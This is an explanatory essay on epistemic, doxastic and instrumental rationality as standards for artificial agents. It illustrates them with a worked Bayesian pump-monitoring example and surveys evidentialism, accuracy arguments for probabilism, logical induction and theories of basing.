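# Epistemic, doxastic and instrumental rationality as standards for artificial agents

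## The three standards and one worked case

Rationality is a standard for judging beliefs, actions and agents. Philosophers have long divided it into a standard for what to believe and a standard for what to do. Many also distinguish a belief that the evidence supports from a belief that someone holds because the evidence supports it. These distinctions give three standards: epistemic, doxastic and instrumental rationality. All three bear on artificial intelligence because engineers now build systems that gather information, draw conclusions and act on them, often with nobody checking each step. Such a system can do well by one of these standards but badly by another.

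### The basic vocabulary

An agent is a system that takes in information and selects actions. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, Russell and Norvig similarly define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as motors or a screen. They admit that even a pocket calculator meets this definition, and treat the notion as a tool for analysing systems rather than a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) collects definitions that also require mobility, truthfulness, benevolence or even rationality. Requiring rationality would make it pointless to ask how rational a given agent is, because every agent would be rational by definition.

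A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), to believe a proposition is roughly to take it to be the case.

Belief in this all-or-nothing sense does not capture how confident someone is. In *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, Titelbaum imagines a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brakes every day but would not bet it on fusion. To describe this difference, we need degrees of belief, or credences, which run from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Bets are one common way to measure a credence. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75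 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is. Whether machines have beliefs or credences is disputed, but a number that a program stores and uses to choose its actions is close enough to a credence for a first example.

Evidence is the information an agent has that bears on whether a proposition is true. A crack in the pump that no sensor has detected is a fact, but it isn't yet evidence for anyone. A goal is a state of affairs that an agent works to bring about. Goals differ from beliefs in how an agent should respond when they don't match the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* illustrates this with a shopping trip. If I believe I have been shopping and find that I haven't, I should drop the belief, but if I intend to go shopping on Wednesday and notice I haven't gone yet, I should keep the intention and go. A norm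 is a rule about what an agent ought to believe or do, which the agent may or may not follow.

With these words in place, each standard takes a sentence:

- *Epistemic rationality* is having the beliefs or credences that one's evidence supports.
- *Doxastic rationality* is holding a supported belief in the right way, because of what supports it and not by luck.
- *Instrumental rationality* is choosing means suited to one's goals, given one's beliefs.

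An agent that meets the doxastic standard also meets the epistemic one, because it can hold a belief on the basis of what supports it only if something does support it. This is why many philosophers treat doxastic rationality as a part of epistemic rationality. The instrumental standard applies only to the choice that follows from the agent's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are well supported.

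### A belief, a process and an agent

People apply the word "rational" to a belief, to the process that produced it, and to the person who holds it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* observes that it is natural to call a justified belief rational, and it is just as natural to call a person rational for holding it. If one of the three is rational, the others still may not be.

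Wedgwood's *Doxastic Rationality* illustrates this with a comparison from Aristotle. If someone's unjust plans happen to require an act that is just in the circumstances, the person does a just act but does not act justly. On Wedgwood's account, a belief can likewise suit a thinker's situation by a fluke. The thinker holds it rationally only if it comes from a disposition (a stable tendency to respond in a certain way) that reliably yields suitable beliefs. A rational thinker needs several such dispositions, which cover a wide range of cases and operate much of the time.

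*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) finds no agreed definition of a rational agent in AI research. It reports that assessment usually concentrates on the results of reasoning, because behaviour is easier to observe than the reasoning behind it. A useless agent can also have a good reasoning process. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives the example of a chess program that would eventually find the right move but might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

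Some recent systems also judge their own work, which makes them harder to assess. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) describes an agent that correctly infers from source code that an attacker could exploit a software library. A reliable evaluator then warns, mistakenly in this case, that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The part of the agent that assesses its conclusions accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its belief. The belief is true, the inference behind it is sound, and the self-assessment is reasonable but wrong. Calling the whole system "rational" or "irrational" would hide most of these differences.

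### The pump case

A simpler example shows how the three standards differ. A monitoring agent looks after a pump and has to judge whether the pump's seal is cracked. Records from similar pumps show that 5% of seals are cracked at any given check, so the agent's *prior*, its starting credence that the seal is cracked, should be 0.05. The pump also has an alarm, which sounds in 90% of cases where the seal is cracked and in 10% of cases where it is intact. The agent knows all these figures when the alarm goes off.

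It helps to picture 1,000 checks. In 50 of them the seal is cracked, and the alarm sounds in 45 of those. In the other 950 the seal is sound, but the alarm sounds anyway in 95. That makes 140 alarms, 45 of them genuine. In probabilities:

P(cracked | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32

The expression on the left means "the probability that the seal is cracked, given that the alarm has sounded". Updating credences by the rules of conditional probability, as in this move from 0.05 to 0.32, is called *conditionalisation*. Although the alarm is fairly good, a crack is still less likely than not, because intact seals are much more common than cracked ones.

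The agent must now decide whether to shut the pump down. Shutting it down costs 10 units whatever the state of the seal. Running it costs 100 if the seal is cracked and nothing if it is sound. If the agent's credence in a crack is *c*, the expected cost of running the pump (the average of the possible costs, weighted by their probabilities) is 100 × *c*. This equals the cost of shutting down when *c* = 0.1, and above that, shutting down is the better choice. After the alarm, *c* is 0.32, so the expected cost of running the pump is 32 and the agent should shut it down. Before the alarm, the expected cost was only 5, so the agent should have kept the pump running.

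Consider four agents that have all just heard the alarm and all have the goal of keeping these costs low.

The *updating agent* works out 0.32 from the prior and the alarm, compares the costs and shuts the pump down. It meets all three standards.

The *default agent* also has a credence of 0.32 and shuts the pump down because 0.32 is above 0.1. It has registered the alarm and has the same records as the updating agent, but a fault stops this information from affecting its credence. A random number generator picked 0.32 as the default value at installation, so the credence matches the evidence only by coincidence. Wedgwood discusses the same possibility for human thinkers, whose credences could in principle conform to every rule of probability by a remarkable accident. Such a thinker would have the right credences but would not hold them rationally.

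The *overconfident agent* has a credence of 0.9 that the seal is cracked, and it shuts the pump down. It has confused the chance of an alarm given a crack, which is 0.9, with the chance of a crack given an alarm. The evidence supports a credence of only 0.32, so the agent fails the epistemic standard, though shutting down is the correct choice at either credence.

Under the usual definition, this agent's credence is not doxastically justified, even though it rests on the alarm. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, say that a belief is doxastically justified when the thinker has sufficient reasons for it, holds it, and holds it in a way that is appropriately connected to those reasons. If we apply these conditions to credences, the overconfident agent fails the first, because nothing it knows supports 0.9. The default agent has the reasons and the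 credence but lacks the connection. Most philosophers explain the connection through *basing*, the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it, though they disagree about what basing is.

The *passive agent* reaches a credence of 0.32 in the same way as the updating agent, then leaves the pump running. There is nothing wrong with its credence, but leaving the pump running has more than three times the expected cost of the alternative.

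| Agent | Credence after the alarm | Action | Epistemic | Doxastic | Instrumental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | 0.32, from the alarm | Shuts down | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Default | 0.32, by chance | Shuts down | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| Overconfident | 0.9 | Shuts down | Fails | Fails | Meets |
| Passive | 0.32, from the alarm | Keeps running | Meets | Meets | Fails |

An engineer who watched only the pump would see three agents do the same correct thing. Their differences appear when circumstances change, such as when the alarm stays silent. The evidence then supports a credence of 0.005/0.86, or about 0.006, and the updating agent leaves the pump alone. The default agent still has a credence of 0.32, so it shuts down a pump that is almost certainly fine.

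Or suppose the alarm sounds but a shutdown costs 50 instead of 10, which raises the threshold to 0.5. The updating agent now keeps the pump running, while the overconfident agent shuts it down. The overconfident agent is still instrumentally rational by the definition above, because shutting down is the right choice for an agent whose credence is 0.9. The fault lies in the credence. Russell and Norvig would not call the choice rational. They define a rational agent as one that selects the action with the best expected performance given its evidence and built-in knowledge, and a bad credence led this agent to a different action. Their definition suits grading a whole system, but the separate standards are more useful for repairing one because they show which part failed.

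After an alarm, there is still a 68% chance that the seal is sound, in which case the passive agent loses nothing and the updating agent loses 10 units for no benefit. That does not make the passive agent's choice a good one. Rationality concerns expected performance, and no designer can build an agent that always picks the action that turns out best. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with a man who sensibly crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that falls from a passing airliner.

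However, the verdict on the passive agent depends on its goal. If its designers had built it to keep the pump running whatever the consequences, it would be choosing effective means, and the objection would be to the goal they gave it.

### Where the terms come from

The oldest of these divisions is between theoretical and practical reason. On one reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as arguably the better one, the two are different systems of norms, with epistemic norms for belief and practical norms for action. Pascal's Wager shows why philosophers keep them apart. Pascal argued that believing in God is the better bet, given what there is to gain if God exists. Titelbaum explains that even if the bet is a good one, there seems to be a sense in which belief would be a mistake for someone whose evidence points strongly to atheism. AI research still uses this division.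 *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates theoretical rationality, for thinking, from practical rationality, for acting.

In writing on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), the more familiar pair is epistemic and instrumental rationality, largely because of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* (Yudkowsky, 2009) defines epistemic rationality as "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs" and instrumental rationality as "systematically achieving your values". Yudkowsky uses probability theory as the standard for the first and decision theory for the second. For example, someone who thinks Bill is more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz at all has broken a law of probability,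 since every jazz-playing accountant plays jazz. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can do the full calculations for most real problems, and that the exact rules are disputed in some unusual cases.

The distinction between instrumental and epistemic rationality probably came from academic philosophy, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Instrumental vs. epistemic rationality*, which uses "instrumental" and "practical" as synonyms. The two terms are not quite the same, because many philosophers think practical reason can also be used to criticise an agent's goals, whereas instrumental rationality takes the goals as given.

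Yudkowsky's first definition also differs from the one in the list above because it makes accuracy the aim, while the one in the list requires support from the evidence. If the seal turns out to be sound, an agent that ignored the alarm and stayed at 0.05 was closer to the truth than the agent that updated to 0.32. The word "systematically" removes most of this difference, since ignoring alarms is a poor way to get accurate beliefs over many checks. It also excludes the default agent, whose random number would not stay accurate for long. Yudkowsky's two terms therefore cover some of what philosophers call doxastic rationality, but he has no separate term for the case where an agent reaches the right credence in the wrong way.

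That third idea has had several names. Roderick Firth introduced the distinction in 1978 as one between propositional and doxastic warrant. Silva and Oliveira record that other philosophers have since written of "ex ante" and "ex post" justification, or of "justified" and "well-founded" belief. Wedgwood prefers the term "rationally held", which he applies to intentions and decisions as well as beliefs. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (2022), a computer science paper, uses "doxastic" more broadly, to mean simply "relating to belief". By that definition, all four pump agents have doxastic states, including the one whose credence came from a random number generator.

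## Epistemic rationality: beliefs that fit the evidence

A belief can be attractive for reasons unrelated to its truth, as Pascal's Wager illustrates. Firth introduced a separate notion of epistemic rationality in the 1950s to keep such reasons apart from evidence. As Thorstad explains in *Against the newer evidentialists*, Firth argued that without this notion we would end up saying that people should believe whatever makes them happy or well off, even against their evidence.

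Roderick Chisholm agreed with Firth that evidence matters to what people ought to believe, but saw no need for a special type of rationality to explain why. Philosophers who side with Chisholm can reach most of Firth's verdicts on other grounds, and the two sides now disagree mainly about unusual cases, such as whether someone may think better of a friend than the evidence warrants. Both sides use the notion of evidential support.

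Gillespie (2023), in *Agent-centered epistemic rationality*, quotes Thomas Kelly as saying that people show epistemic rationality, roughly, when they believe what their evidence strongly supports and don't believe what it makes improbable. The best-known theory of this kind is *evidentialism*. In the version that Richard Feldman and Earl Conee published in 1985, an attitude towards a proposition (belief, disbelief or suspended judgement) is justified for a person at a time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time.

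### How much support a belief needs

Kelly's definition leaves open how strong the support must be. One answer treats believing as a gamble on the truth. Say that a true belief is worth *R*, a false one costs *W*, and suspending judgement is worth nothing. For someone whose credence in a proposition is *p*, believing it has an expected value of

*pR* − (1 − *p*)*W*

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *W*/(*R* + *W*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) uses this result to show how two people with the same evidence could rationally differ. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.65. Someone with *R* = 2 and *W* = 3 has a threshold of 0.6 and should believe the proposition, while someone with *R* = 1 and *W* = 2 has a threshold of about 0.67 and should suspend judgement.

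Lotteries are a problem for any threshold of this kind. If a fair lottery has 100 tickets and one winner, the credence that a given ticket will lose should be 0.99. With a threshold of 0.9, a rational person would have to believe of each ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. The credences don't conflict, which is one advantage of stating the norms for credences instead of beliefs.

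### Probabilism and conditionalisation

*Probabilism* says that rational credences obey the laws of probability. If C(X) is an agent's credence in X, then:

- C(X) = 1 if X is a logical truth, and C(X) = 0 if X is a contradiction.
- C(X or Y) = C(X) + C(Y) if X and Y cannot both be true.

Credences that obey these laws are *coherent*. These laws imply that C(X) and C(not-X) add up to 1, and that nobody should be more confident in a proposition than in something it entails. Yudkowsky's example of the jazz-playing accountant illustrates the second implication.

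Probabilism applies to credences at a single time. Conditionalisation, which took the updating agent from 0.05 to 0.32, says how they should change. If an agent learns E and nothing more, and C(E) was above 0, then its new credence in any X should be

C<sub>new</sub>(X) = C(X | E) = C(X and E) / C(E)

For the pump, that is 0.045/0.14, or about 0.32. The rule assumes that the agent becomes certain of E, but Richard Jeffrey pointed out that experience often leaves an agent less than certain. In a noisy plant room, the agent might be only 80% sure that the alarm sounded. Jeffrey's more general rule averages the credences in a crack with and without the alarm, weighted by how likely each case is. This gives 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 0.006, or about 0.26.

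### The accuracy argument

One traditional argument that credences should obey these laws is that a bookmaker could exploit an agent who breaks them. In 1998, James Joyce gave a different argument, which appeals only to how close credences are to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* calls it the original dominance argument for probabilism.

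The argument needs a scoring rule, a formula that penalises a credence by its distance from the truth. The usual example is the Brier score. It treats 1 as the ideal credence in a true proposition and 0 as the ideal credence in a false one, squares the gap between each credence and its ideal, and adds up the squares. Take an agent with a credence of 0.6 in *p* and also 0.6 in not-*p*. If *p* is true, its penalty is

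(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

If *p* is false, the two terms swap and the total is again 0.52. An agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. The first agent can therefore work out, without learning anything about *p*, that the second agent's credences are closer to the truth. In decision theory, the second pair is said to *dominate* the first.

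A theorem generalises the example. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set over the same propositions has a lower penalty however the world turns out. No alternative dominates a coherent set. Probabilism follows if it is irrational to keep credences when an undominated alternative is certain to be more accurate.

The theorem assumes that the scoring rule is *continuous*, so the penalty never jumps when a credence changes slightly. It also assumes that the rule is *strictly proper*, which means that an agent with coherent credences always expects a lower penalty from its own credences than from any others. For example, if an agent's credence in a crack is 0.32, the expected penalty of a credence *x* under the squared rule is 0.32(1 − *x*)² + 0.68*x*², which is lowest at *x* = 0.32.

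If the rule penalised the distance from the truth instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.32(1 − *x*) + 0.68*x*, which is lowest at *x* = 0. An agent that was 32% confident that there was a crack would then expect to do best by being certain there was none. The dominance argument would also fail, because confidences of 0.6 in both *p* and its negation have a total penalty of 1 whether or not *p* is true, and so do confidences of 0.5 in both.

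Much therefore depends on strict propriety. Joyce later defended it by arguing that every coherent set of credences is the only rational response to some possible body of evidence. If a scoring rule gave an alternative the same expected score as one of those sets, calculated from that set's own credences, someone who held the set could rationally switch without new evidence. Alan Hájek has criticised this defence.

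Another objection is that adding up the penalties seems to reward having fewer opinions. If the agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 stops having any opinion about not-*p*, its total penalty falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Averaging the penalties removes that reward, but then the best state is to have a credence of 1 in a single logical truth and no other opinions.

The argument also assumes that an agent's credences don't affect what they are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mind-reader who controls whether *p* is true. If the agent's credences are 0.8 in *p* and 0.1 in not-*p*, the mind-reader makes *p* true. Otherwise, the mind-reader makes *p* true or false, whichever leaves the agent's credence in *p* further from the truth. The credences of 0.8 and 0.1 are incoherent, but their penalty is only 0.05, while the penalty for any others is at least 0.25. Joyce and Richard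 Pettigrew accept that probabilism doesn't apply in such cases, but some critics think the cases are a reason to abandon the argument.

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave a similar argument for conditionalisation. If the scoring rule is strictly proper and an agent knows which pieces of evidence it might receive, the plans with the lowest expected penalty by its current credences are exactly those that conditionalise. In the pump case, an agent that plans to keep its credence in a crack at 0.05 whether or not the alarm sounds has an expected penalty of 0.0475 for that credence. If it plans to move to 0.32 when the alarm sounds and to 0.006 when it doesn't, the expected penalty falls to about 0.036.

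### Coherent credences that ignore the evidence

An agent can satisfy both norms and still disregard its evidence. Suppose the pump agent starts with a credence of 0.05 in a crack and treats the alarm as irrelevant, so its credence in a crack given an alarm is also 0.05. When the alarm sounds, the agent conditionalises and its credence stays at 0.05. Its credences are coherent before and after the alarm. Its mistake was to ignore, when setting its starting credences, the records showing that alarms are nine times as common with cracked seals as with intact ones.

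All-or-nothing beliefs can go wrong in the same way. Thorstad discusses David Christensen's example of Charlie, who eats a bar of soap every morning. It always tastes terrible and makes him sick. He now believes that from today soap will taste great and improve his health, so he concludes that today's bar will taste great. This conclusion fits his other belief, but all his evidence is against both.

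Some further norm has to link credences to evidence. One candidate, for evidence about objective chances, is David Lewis's *Principal Principle*. Roughly, an agent who knows that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and knows nothing more specific about the toss, should have a credence of 0.7 in heads. But this kind of norm can conflict with the pursuit of accuracy. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine someone who knows the chance is 0.7 and has a credence of 0.7 in heads but 0.6 in tails. These credences are incoherent, so under the Brier score some other pairs are more accurate whichever way the coin lands, but none of those pairs has 0.7 for heads. Lowering only the credence in tails reduces the total penalty if the coin lands heads but increases it if the coin lands tails.

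Pettigrew argues that accuracy can support the Principal Principle if it is irrational to hold credences that have lower expected accuracy than some suitable alternative under every possible chance function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a full justification would still have to explain why credences should defer to chances. Meacham also questions whether accuracy alone can justify norms about evidence. The accuracy argument is therefore a much stronger case for coherence than for following the evidence, which is the part of epistemic rationality that Firth and Kelly had in mind.

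### Judging well and believing badly

The norms so far all apply to beliefs or credences. Gillespie argues that this leaves out part of epistemic rationality, and criticizes "belief-centered" views, on which only beliefs can be epistemically rational, or agents are rational only because their beliefs are.

Gillespie describes two people who reason well but cannot get rid of a bad belief. April judges, correctly and on good evidence, that people of all races deserve equal moral respect, but a biased belief from childhood survives her best reasoning, and she may not know she has it. Timmy is a doctoral student in mathematics with excellent grades and praise from his professors. When he reflects, he concludes from this evidence that he is suited to the career, but he still can't help believing that he isn't. Gillespie accepts that both beliefs are irrational but says that April and Timmy themselves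 are epistemically rational, because they are handling their evidence as well as anyone could ask them to.

A defender of the belief-centred view might reply that we think well of April because she is so close to having a rational belief. Her evidence supports the proposition that all races deserve equal respect, and she would believe it rationally if her judgement led her to believe it. Gillespie answers that April's good judgement is what would make the belief rational. If judging well can make a belief rational, it must have some epistemic merit of its own, even when no belief follows.

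Another reply is that April probably does have a relevant rational belief: that she *ought* to believe in equal respect. Gillespie points out that people can follow evidence well without any view about what they ought to believe, as investigators often do when they reach a tentative conclusion partway through a case. In a more fanciful example, Ralph, a detective, has an implant that delays his beliefs by one second. He sees that the evidence clears a suspect, but lightning kills him before the belief forms. It would be odd to call his investigation irrational because he died before forming the belief.

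All these cases depend on treating judgement as a conscious act separate from belief. If sincerely judging something already involves believing it, then April has two conflicting beliefs, one rational and one not, and her case is no longer a counterexample. Even if Gillespie is right, evidentialism can survive as a theory of belief. The cases would refute only the claim that someone's epistemic rationality depends entirely on which of their beliefs the evidence supports. Gillespie suggests also assessing their *epistemic policies*, the general commitments that guide their thinking, such as not closing an inquiry before gathering enough relevant evidence.

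### Whether gathering evidence falls under epistemic norms

That policy concerns how someone investigates a question, and philosophers disagree about whether epistemic norms apply to investigation. Evidentialism in its usual form doesn't cover investigation, so an agent that never checks the alarm could still meet the evidentialist standard if its credence fits the little evidence it has. Feldman accepts this and describes evidentialism as a theory of rationality at a single time.

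Jane Friedman treats norms for belief as norms for inquiry. On one of her principles, someone who wants to figure out the answer to a question ought to take the steps necessary to do so. Thorstad's *Inquiry and the epistemic* illustrates how this principle can conflict with norms for belief. In the example, Holmes is interviewing a murder witness when he notices a bird flying strangely outside the window. If he watches the bird, he will form a well-supported belief about it, which evidentialism seems to permit. But he will also miss testimony he needs, which Friedman's principle forbids. Because Friedman thinks both norms govern inquiry, she sees this conflict as a contradiction, and she suggests that the traditional norms for belief will probably have to change.

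Thorstad answers that the norms apply to different things, namely inquiry and belief. Watching the bird would be an irrational way to investigate the murder, but the resulting belief about the bird would be rational. Conversely, a laboratory director who ignores signs that her staff dislike her, because facing them would ruin her productivity, might be choosing a good strategy for answering her research questions. But if she believes that they love her, that belief is still irrational.

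Separating the two sets of norms doesn't settle whether norms of inquiry are epistemic. In the same paper, Thorstad says that some are, if epistemic norms are those that derive from the value of things like true belief. An example is a duty to gather evidence in order to acquire true beliefs. Thorstad's later book, *Inquiry under Bounds*, denies that inquiry has any epistemic norms. Alexandra Peláez summarises the book's arguments in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*. People often inquire for practical reasons, as when they check the weather before a picnic. They also tend to criticise inquiries on practical grounds, for example as a waste of time. Finally, Thorstad argues that epistemic norms for inquiry would explain nothing that other norms don't already explain.

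Peláez objects that someone who wastes a week investigating a conspiracy theory can still do it well or badly, depending on how they weigh counterevidence and whether they rely on good sources. Thorstad replies that an activity can have internal standards that are not epistemic. Choosing a breakfast cereal has standards of relevance too, but few philosophers would call them epistemic.

Scoring rules offer some support for the other side. Building on work by I. J. Good, Wayne Myrvold showed that if an investigation uses no resources and might change an agent's credences, the agent should expect it to make them more accurate, as measured by a strictly proper rule. This is why listening for the alarm lowers the pump agent's expected penalty from 0.0475 to about 0.036. The agent therefore has a purely epistemic reason to listen, even if nobody needs to decide what to do with the pump. Thorstad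 could accept that reason and still deny that it creates a separate epistemic duty. Real investigations take time and money, and the theorem doesn't determine how much of either to spend on a given improvement in accuracy.

### Reasoners with limited time

The norms for credences also make no allowance for the time thinking takes. Probabilism requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* notes that most formal models assume a version of *logical omniscience*, in which a rational agent sees every logical entailment immediately.

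No physical reasoner can check all its beliefs for consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites Christopher Cherniak's calculation for just 140 logically independent beliefs. Going through the roughly 1.4 × 10<sup>42</sup> combinations of truth values would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years. One response is to treat norms such as consistency as ideals that real reasoners should approximate, much as physicists start with models that leave out friction. But physicists later add friction back, while many philosophers treat their idealised norms as the final answer.

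Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, propose a standard that a computer program can meet. They start with the example of a computer that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Someone who knows the program but hasn't run it is uncertain about the output, and could remove that uncertainty by thinking more, without observing anything further. Probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, then that follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent agent must be at least as confident that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

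Their alternative treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A credence of 0.5 on a given day means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 50 cents that day. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction outputs more and more theorems. Traders decide what to buy and sell based on the day and the history of prices, using strategies computable in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days).

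A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit, counting at each stage every outcome that deduction has not yet ruled out. For example, if the reasoner priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof appeared, make 50 cents on every further share. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it. In ordinary betting arguments for probabilism, the agent must not be exploitable by any bookmaker, even one who knows a theorem that the agent has yet to prove. A logical inductor doesn't need to be omniscient, because it only has to resist traders that use efficient strategies.

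Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such process of deduction. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one and searches each day for prices at which the combined trader has no profitable trade. To guarantee that such prices exist, they require traders to respond smoothly to price changes. Otherwise traders could profit from a sentence such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" by buying it at any price below 50 cents and selling it at any other price.

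Several guarantees follow from the criterion:

- The credence in each sentence settles down to a fixed value. If it kept swinging between, say, 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- The values that the credences approach are fully coherent, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.
- If a program can quickly write out a list of theorems, the credence in the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows, even if the proofs take far longer to find.
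- If the digits of π really are hard to predict, the credence that the *n*th digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

The third guarantee covers cases such as a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. A logical inductor eventually becomes confident that the next output will be one of the three, long before it could run the program to check. A mathematician might similarly come to trust a colleague whose unproved claims keep turning out to be right.

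However, all four guarantees concern the long run. The first two describe where credences end up after unlimited time, and allow them to be incoherent on any particular day. The third ensures that credences become accurate after some finite number of days, but gives no useful limit on how many. A sequence of credences can be absurd for the first million days and still meet the criterion if it behaves well afterwards. *Logical Induction* describes its algorithm as impractical. The algorithm uses computing power inefficiently and cannot decide which questions are worth thinking about, so it would be little help to a pump controller with ten seconds to act.

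## Doxastic rationality: beliefs held for good reasons

An agent could satisfy all the norms for belief and credence described so far by luck. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) discuss a case from Hilary Kornblith. Alfred has good reason to believe a proposition *p*, and to believe that if *p* is true then *q* is true. He also believes *q*, which follows by *modus ponens*. But he distrusts that rule of inference, and believes *q* only because he likes how the sentence expressing it sounds. It is rational for Alfred to believe *q*, given his evidence, but he doesn't believe it rationally.

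It can also be rational for someone to believe a proposition they have never considered. If a reliable friend says he will be home tonight, you have good reason to believe he will probably be there, even if you never think about it. But you can't rationally believe it without believing it.

### How philosophers drew the distinction

In 1978, Firth separated propositional from doxastic warrant and listed several ways to hold a well-supported belief badly, which Neta quotes in *Two Legacies of Goldman's Epistemology*. Someone might hold it because it is comforting, because a hypnotist suggested it, or because they made two logical mistakes that cancel out. Suppose a pump agent misreads its records and takes the ratio of cracked to sound seals to be twice its true value. It also thinks that alarms are 4.5 times as common with cracked seals as with sound ones, when the true figure is 9. After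 an alarm, it will still arrive at the correct credence of 0.32. *Propositional Justification and Infinitism* quotes Firth's further point that we need to know how the person's mind has worked to assess doxastic warrant.

Alvin Goldman drew the same distinction in 1979 under different names. *Ex post* justification applies to beliefs someone holds, while *ex ante* justification concerns whether a proposition is suitable for someone to believe, whether or not they believe it. Goldman explains ex ante justification in terms of ex post. Roughly, a belief someone holds is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. A proposition is justified ex ante for someone if they could apply a reliable process to their current state of mind and almost immediately arrive at an ex post justified belief in it.

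Feldman and Conee start from evidence instead. They call a justified attitude *well-founded* if the person holds it on the basis of evidence that it fits and has no more inclusive body of evidence that it doesn't fit. A juror might see the defendant's fingerprints on the weapon, hear an alibi, and then see proof that the alibi was false. The fingerprints alone support a guilty verdict, and so does all the evidence together, but the fingerprints and the alibi without the proof do not. If the juror relies on the fingerprints and doesn't consider the alibi, her belief in the defendant's guilt is justified but not well-founded. The same is true of Alfred's belief in *q*.

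Gillespie states the distinction in terms of rationality. A proposition is *propositionally rational* for an agent if the agent's evidence sufficiently supports it. A *doxastically rational* belief meets the same three conditions as a doxastically justified one: the agent believes the proposition, the evidence supports it, and the belief is appropriately connected to that support.

Not everyone accepts the third condition. Silva and Oliveira set out an argument against it by comparing beliefs with actions. If someone saves a child from death only in order to harm the child years later, their reasons are terrible, but on many moral theories the rescue is still permissible. If bad reasons don't make an action unjustified, it is unclear why they should make a belief unjustified. Oliveira has replied that people choose their actions but not their beliefs. On this view, calling an action justified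 means that it was a permissible choice, while calling a belief justified compares it with the ideal of believing the right thing for the right reason. Other philosophers think people have enough control over their beliefs for the comparison with actions to hold. The dispute matters less if we use two terms, as Feldman and Conee do, because we can then call Alfred's belief justified and still criticise how he holds it.

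### What basing might be

Most philosophers think the connection that the third condition requires is basing, and there are two main accounts of it. On causal accounts, a belief is based on a reason if the reason caused it. The difficulty is that a reason can cause a belief without the belief seeming to be based on it. For example, the evidence at a trial might shock a juror so much that she faints, hits her head and wakes up convinced that the defendant is guilty.

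On doxastic accounts, a belief is based on a reason if the person has a further belief that the reason supports it. These accounts have a similar difficulty. Silva and Oliveira imagine someone who believes that they never have false beliefs. Even if this person treats that belief as evidence for everything else they believe, it hardly follows that all their other beliefs are based on it. Some philosophers combine the causal and doxastic accounts, requiring both a cause and a further belief.

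A case from Keith Lehrer challenges the causal account. A lawyer believes that a client is innocent because of a card reading. He later acquires good evidence of the client's innocence and recognises that it is good, but still only the cards sustain his belief. Lehrer thought that the lawyer now knows the client is innocent, which would mean that a reason can be the basis of a belief without causing it. Goldman disagrees, because it seems wrong to say that the lawyer knows or has a justified belief as long as the belief results solely from the cards.

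### Why basing is not sufficient

Whatever basing is, basing a belief on good reasons may not be enough for doxastic rationality. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri describes two basketball fans, Mr Ponens and Mr Lacy. Both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the two teams will play. From these premises, and no others, both conclude that the Spurs will win. Ponens uses modus ponens, but Lacy uses a rule that Turri calls *modus profusus*, which allows him to infer any conclusion from any two premises, so he could just as well have concluded that the Spurs will lose.

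Lacy's evidence supports his belief, and he bases the belief on that evidence, but the belief is not doxastically justified. His belief counts as based on the evidence under both accounts of basing, because Turri stipulates that the premises caused both men's beliefs and that both men consider the premises an excellent reason for the conclusion.

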